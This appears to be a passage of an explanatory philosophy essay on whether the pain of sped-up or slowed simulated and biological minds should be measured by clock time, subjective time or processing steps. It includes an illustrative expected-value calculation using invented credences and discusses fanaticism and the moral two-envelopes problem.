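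The last column doesn't require a body made of flesh, because Thompson and Cosmelli define a body by its organisation, as a system that sustains itself and controls its own exchange with the outside world. But they say that the brain in the vat needs limbs and senses that are "synthetic, not virtual". A virtual body doesn't sustain itself, since the computer's owners and power supply keep it going, and running its virtual world faster wouldn't change that. Other enactivists might disagree. Campero and colleagues point out that enactivism covers a family of objections to digital consciousness, from the claim that no computer can reproduce the coupling between a creature and its world to the claim that only living things can be conscious.

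The slow simulation is in the opposite position to the accelerated brain. If it runs 1,000 times slower than a brain, a cup falls in less than half a felt millisecond and a day passes in 86 felt seconds. It could never learn to catch anything, but it might learn how its view of a growing vine or a rising tide changed as it moved a camera very slowly.

Smaller speedups would cause much smaller problems. Felt gravity is inversely proportional to the square of k, so at a k of about 2.4 a cup would seem to fall as slowly as it does on the Moon, where gravity is a sixth as strong. Astronauts learned to walk there quickly, although their brains ran at normal speed and nothing else about their timing had changed.

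## How should the welfare of an accelerated mind be counted if these theories are true?

Suppose a simulated subject is in steady pain, and the simulation runs for one clock hour at 1,000 times normal speed (k = 1,000). On the step-count view, she feels 1,000 hours of pain, or about six weeks. If clock time is the right measure, she suffers for one hour, and if experience needs living tissue, she doesn't suffer at all. Anyone deciding how much stopping the simulation is worth has to choose between these answers or find a way to average them.

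Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, thought that the value of a pleasure or pain depends partly on its duration, but, as Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) points out, he didn't say whether he meant actual or subjective duration. The two rarely differ by much for ordinary people, but they could differ enormously for digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect that such minds could think at least thousands of times faster than people, and they think subjective time is the correct measure of what someone gains from a longer life. A mind that fitted thousands of subjective years into a calendar year could then have a far stronger claim to resources than any human. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, as summarized in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, warns that if conscious AI systems can suffer, people could copy them and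 run them at high speed, which could produce suffering on an unprecedented scale.

### Does a pain get worse by feeling longer?

Mogensen accepts that a minute may feel longer to one mind than to another, but denies that this in itself makes a minute of pain worse. He asks what felt duration consists in, and then whether that matters to someone in pain. He considers the two accounts he finds most plausible, on which felt duration depends on the speed of thought or on the number of frames of experience.

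If a pain feels long because the sufferer's thoughts and memories are racing, Mogensen sees no reason why it should be worse than an equally intense pain accompanied by slower thoughts. Racing thoughts can make a pain worse indirectly, for example by making someone dread what comes next, but that changes the pain's intensity, and he is asking only about duration.

The frame account looks more promising, because if longer pains are made up of frames, more frames seem to mean more pain. Mogensen replies by imagining a mind whose experience is continuous. It has no definite number of frames, or infinitely many, or a single one that lasts as long as it stays conscious. If it has a single one, counting frames would make eight hours of pain no worse for it than one second. So pain can't add up by frames in every mind, and anyone who wants to count frames has to explain why they matter.

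He considers two explanations. A mind with finer temporal resolution might feel brief peaks of pain that a coarser mind would average out, and some philosophers think the badness of pain rises faster than its intensity. If badness is the square of intensity, a pain that alternates evenly between 2 and 8 has an average badness of 34, compared with 25 for a steady pain of 5. But neither explanation gives a reason to think that a steady pain gets worse when the frames come faster.

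The other explanation is that consciousness flickers. Suppose that each frame of pain lasts x milliseconds and an unconscious gap of y milliseconds follows it. If the frames come faster but stay the same length, they fill up the gaps, and the pain gets worse by a factor of at most

1 + y/x.

If frames and gaps are equally long, the limit is 2, however large k is. For a limit of 1,000, the gaps would have to be 999 times as long as the frames, so an ordinary person would be conscious for only 3.6 seconds of each waking hour. Even then, the pain would be worse because it filled more clock time, so this explanation supports measuring pain by clock time.

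### The argument from identical lives

Cases like the replays of Simone's life at different speeds lead many people to believe that felt duration matters. If every run feels the same from the inside, it seems every run must be equally good or bad for her. Vacchablogga states the underlying principle that two experiences have the same intrinsic value if what it is like to have them is exactly the same.

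Mogensen objects that we can call two runs "the same from the inside" only after matching the moments of one with the moments of the other. If we match them by clock time, the runs are very different. If we match them by felt time, we have assumed that felt time is what counts. And if any matching will do, a steady pain that lasts one second is the same from the inside as one that lasts two. Lee pairs a five-minute pain with a fifteen-minute one in this way. Mogensen thinks the two-second pain is plainly worse than the one-second pain.

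This is a good objection to the principle but a weaker one to the step-count view. If both minds run at the same speed, the mind in pain for two seconds goes through twice as many steps, so the step-count view also implies that its pain is worse. The views disagree only if that mind runs at half speed, and then it is much less obvious that its pain is worse.

The other argument for treating the runs as equal is based on the Turing machine, a model of computation that leaves out seconds. Mogensen thinks this argument "fetishizes" a well-known limitation of the model, since leaving seconds out is no evidence that they don't matter to experience. The argument works only if a mind is essentially that kind of computation, which dynamicists deny.

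One can make the same case without computers, using two identical brains that go through the same physical events, one of them twice as fast (k = 2). It is natural to think that a headache is equally bad in both, although it lasts half as long in the faster one, and this judgement doesn't depend on a theory of computation. Mogensen could answer that a list of events in order also leaves out their duration, so the list can't show that duration is irrelevant. That is true, but it doesn't refute the judgement about the headache.

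### Adding up over the subject

Kalish, in *The Subject in Subjective Time*, tries to explain why the headaches would be equally bad. Let E(t) be how good or bad someone's experience is at clock time t. On what Kalish calls the container view, people are containers for amounts of value, and the natural way to find the total is to add it up over clock time:

∫ E(t) dt

On the subject view, pains and pleasures matter because they happen to someone, so we should add them up over the subject. If T(t) measures how far the subject's mental processing has got by time t, the total is

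∫ E(t) T′(t) dt

where T′(t) is the speed of that processing. In the accelerated brain this speed is k, so an hour of constant pain counts k times as much as on the container view.

Kalish thinks Mogensen's judgement about racing thoughts concerns the wrong kind of thought. Speeding up someone's inner monologue makes the monologue race, but speeding up the processes with which they perceive and react makes the world seem slow, and Kalish thinks those processes are, in a sense, the person. This criticism is fair for the accelerated brain, where the processes behind the pain speed up along with everything else. Kalish reports Mogensen's reply that we might just as well be our feelings as our thoughts.

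Kalish responds that adding up pain over clock time is like mismeasuring a hormone. A brain that uses up a fixed quantity of a hormone at half speed still uses the same quantity, but someone who measured how much was in use at each instant and added up the instants would get twice as much. Kalish thinks that adding up pain this way makes a similar mistake. The comparison is helpful, but it assumes that pain is a quantity that a brain uses up, like a hormone. Pain could instead be more like the temperature of a room. A room that is too hot for two hours has been too hot for twice as long as one that is too hot for an hour, whatever is going on inside it. Kalish admits that a mental state that lasts without changing may be a counterexample to the theory.

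### No experience, or a different amount of it?

All this assumes that the simulated woman has experiences. According to integrated information theory, McFadden's field theory, Orch OR, and the views of Searle and Seth, she feels no pain, however fast the simulation runs. Someone who accepts one of these views can decide what to do about her without choosing between Mogensen and Kalish.

On other views, she is in pain but doesn't suffer for 1,000 hours. If a moment of experience lasts a fixed number of milliseconds, she has as many moments in an hour as anyone else. So if the step-count view is false, her pain could count for one hour or for nothing, which makes a big difference to whether anyone should stop the simulation.

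Most theories that tie experience to physical processes rule out consciousness in digital simulations, so for them the question of duration arises mainly for the accelerated brain and the neuromorphic copy. In integrated information theory, an accelerated person has more experiences per hour, but those experiences don't add up to a total felt length. In Orch OR, if gravity doesn't speed up with the biology, conscious moments come at about the normal rate, so anyone who measures pain by counting moments would count one hour for her, not 1,000. These are inferences, since neither theory includes an account of welfare.

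### A calculation with invented credences

Nobody knows which theory is right, so one approach is to give each a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 100%, and average their answers, weighted by credence. Campero and colleagues recommend dividing credence among the objections to digital consciousness, and note that digital consciousness still deserves attention if any credence is left over. The credences below are invented to show the arithmetic. The table gives hours of pain per clock hour at k = 1,000, assuming a neuromorphic copy has a 50% chance of having the right physical parts.

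| View | Credence | Fast simulation | Neuromorphic copy | Accelerated brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience needs the right physical process, and pain adds up at the speed of that process | 40% | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Experience needs the right physical process, and pain adds up by the clock | 20% | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Running the program is enough, and pain adds up by the clock | 25% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
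| Running the program is enough, and faster frames fill gaps as long as the frames | 10% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Step-count view | 5% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected total | 100% | 50.45 | 250.55 | 450.65 |

For the fast simulation, with k at least 2, the expected total is

0.25 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.05 × k = 0.45 + 0.05k.

The step-count view accounts for half of this expected value at k = 9 and 99% at k = 1,000. If we cut our credence in it to 0.1% and moved the difference to the views on which the simulation feels nothing, it would still account for about two thirds at k = 1,000. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, found a similar pattern in forecasts of the number of digital minds, where unlikely scenarios with very high numbers have the most influence on the expected value.

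For the accelerated brain, however, most of the expected total comes from the 40% credence in the first view. Someone who rejects the step-count view entirely may therefore still have to take a large k seriously when a living brain speeds up.

For a slow simulation, the clock-based view dominates the expected total. If a program contains one hour of pain at a brain's speed but runs 1,000 times slower, it takes 1,000 clock hours. The step-count view counts one hour of pain and the clock-based view counts 1,000, so a 25% credence in the clock-based view contributes 250 expected hours. If a painful program has to run, the clock-based view implies that running it as fast as possible causes the least pain.

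### Objections to the calculation

The credences are guesses, and the result is very sensitive to them. *From cacophony to hierarchy* uses a similar method to estimate the probability that current language models are conscious, and its estimates range from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the assumptions. The calculation here also requires a guess about duration, which is multiplied by k.

The calculation can also let a theory with very low credence determine the choice, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) illustrates this with a firefighting robot that gives 99% credence to utilitarianism and 1% to a duty-based theory. If the robot maximises the credence-weighted sum of the two theories' values, the duty-based theory determines its choice because its values are so much larger.

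This worry is less serious here than it looks, because faster minds need more hardware. Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson's estimate that doubling a mind's speed would at first require close to twice as much hardware. A computer that could run one simulated person at k = 1,000 could therefore run about 1,000 people at normal speed. With the credences in the table, each of these people has 0.4 expected hours of pain per clock hour, since every view except the first two counts them equally. The total is 400 hours, about eight times as much as for the one fast mind. Using the hardware for copies therefore raises the expected total more than using it for speed, without relying on the 5% credence in the step-count view.

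The choice of units is a harder problem. Suppose we are certain that the accelerated brain has experience, and have 10% credence that pain adds up by steps and 90% that it adds up by the clock. If an hour of an ordinary person's pain counts as one unit on both views, the accelerated person's hour counts as 1,000 units by steps and 1 by the clock, for an expected value of 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1 = 100.9 units. But if her hour counts as one unit on both views, the ordinary hour counts as 0.001 units by steps and 1 by the clock. Its expected value is 0.9001 units, so her pain is only 1.11 times as bad as the ordinary person's.

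Brian Tomasik raised this problem for animals in *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*. If there is a modest chance that small brains matter as much as large ones, small animals dominate the expected total because there are so many of them. But one can also argue the reverse, that more is at stake if large brains matter much more. Tomasik thinks the problem has no solution when the uncertainty is moral, because different moral theories have no common unit. *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* defends one attempt to compare the welfare of different animals. It accepts that some averaging of this kind is inappropriate, but argues that the project escapes the problem because it doesn't average across moral theories.

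The same distinction applies to the calculation above. Whether a computer running a brain model feels anything is a factual question, and we can average over the answers using a single scale of value. But Mogensen and Kalish could agree about everything that happens in an accelerated brain and still disagree about how bad it is. The obvious unit for comparing their views is an hour of ordinary human pain, since people know what that is like and both views count it as one hour. However, they agree about it only because clock time and the subject's own time are the same at k = 1.
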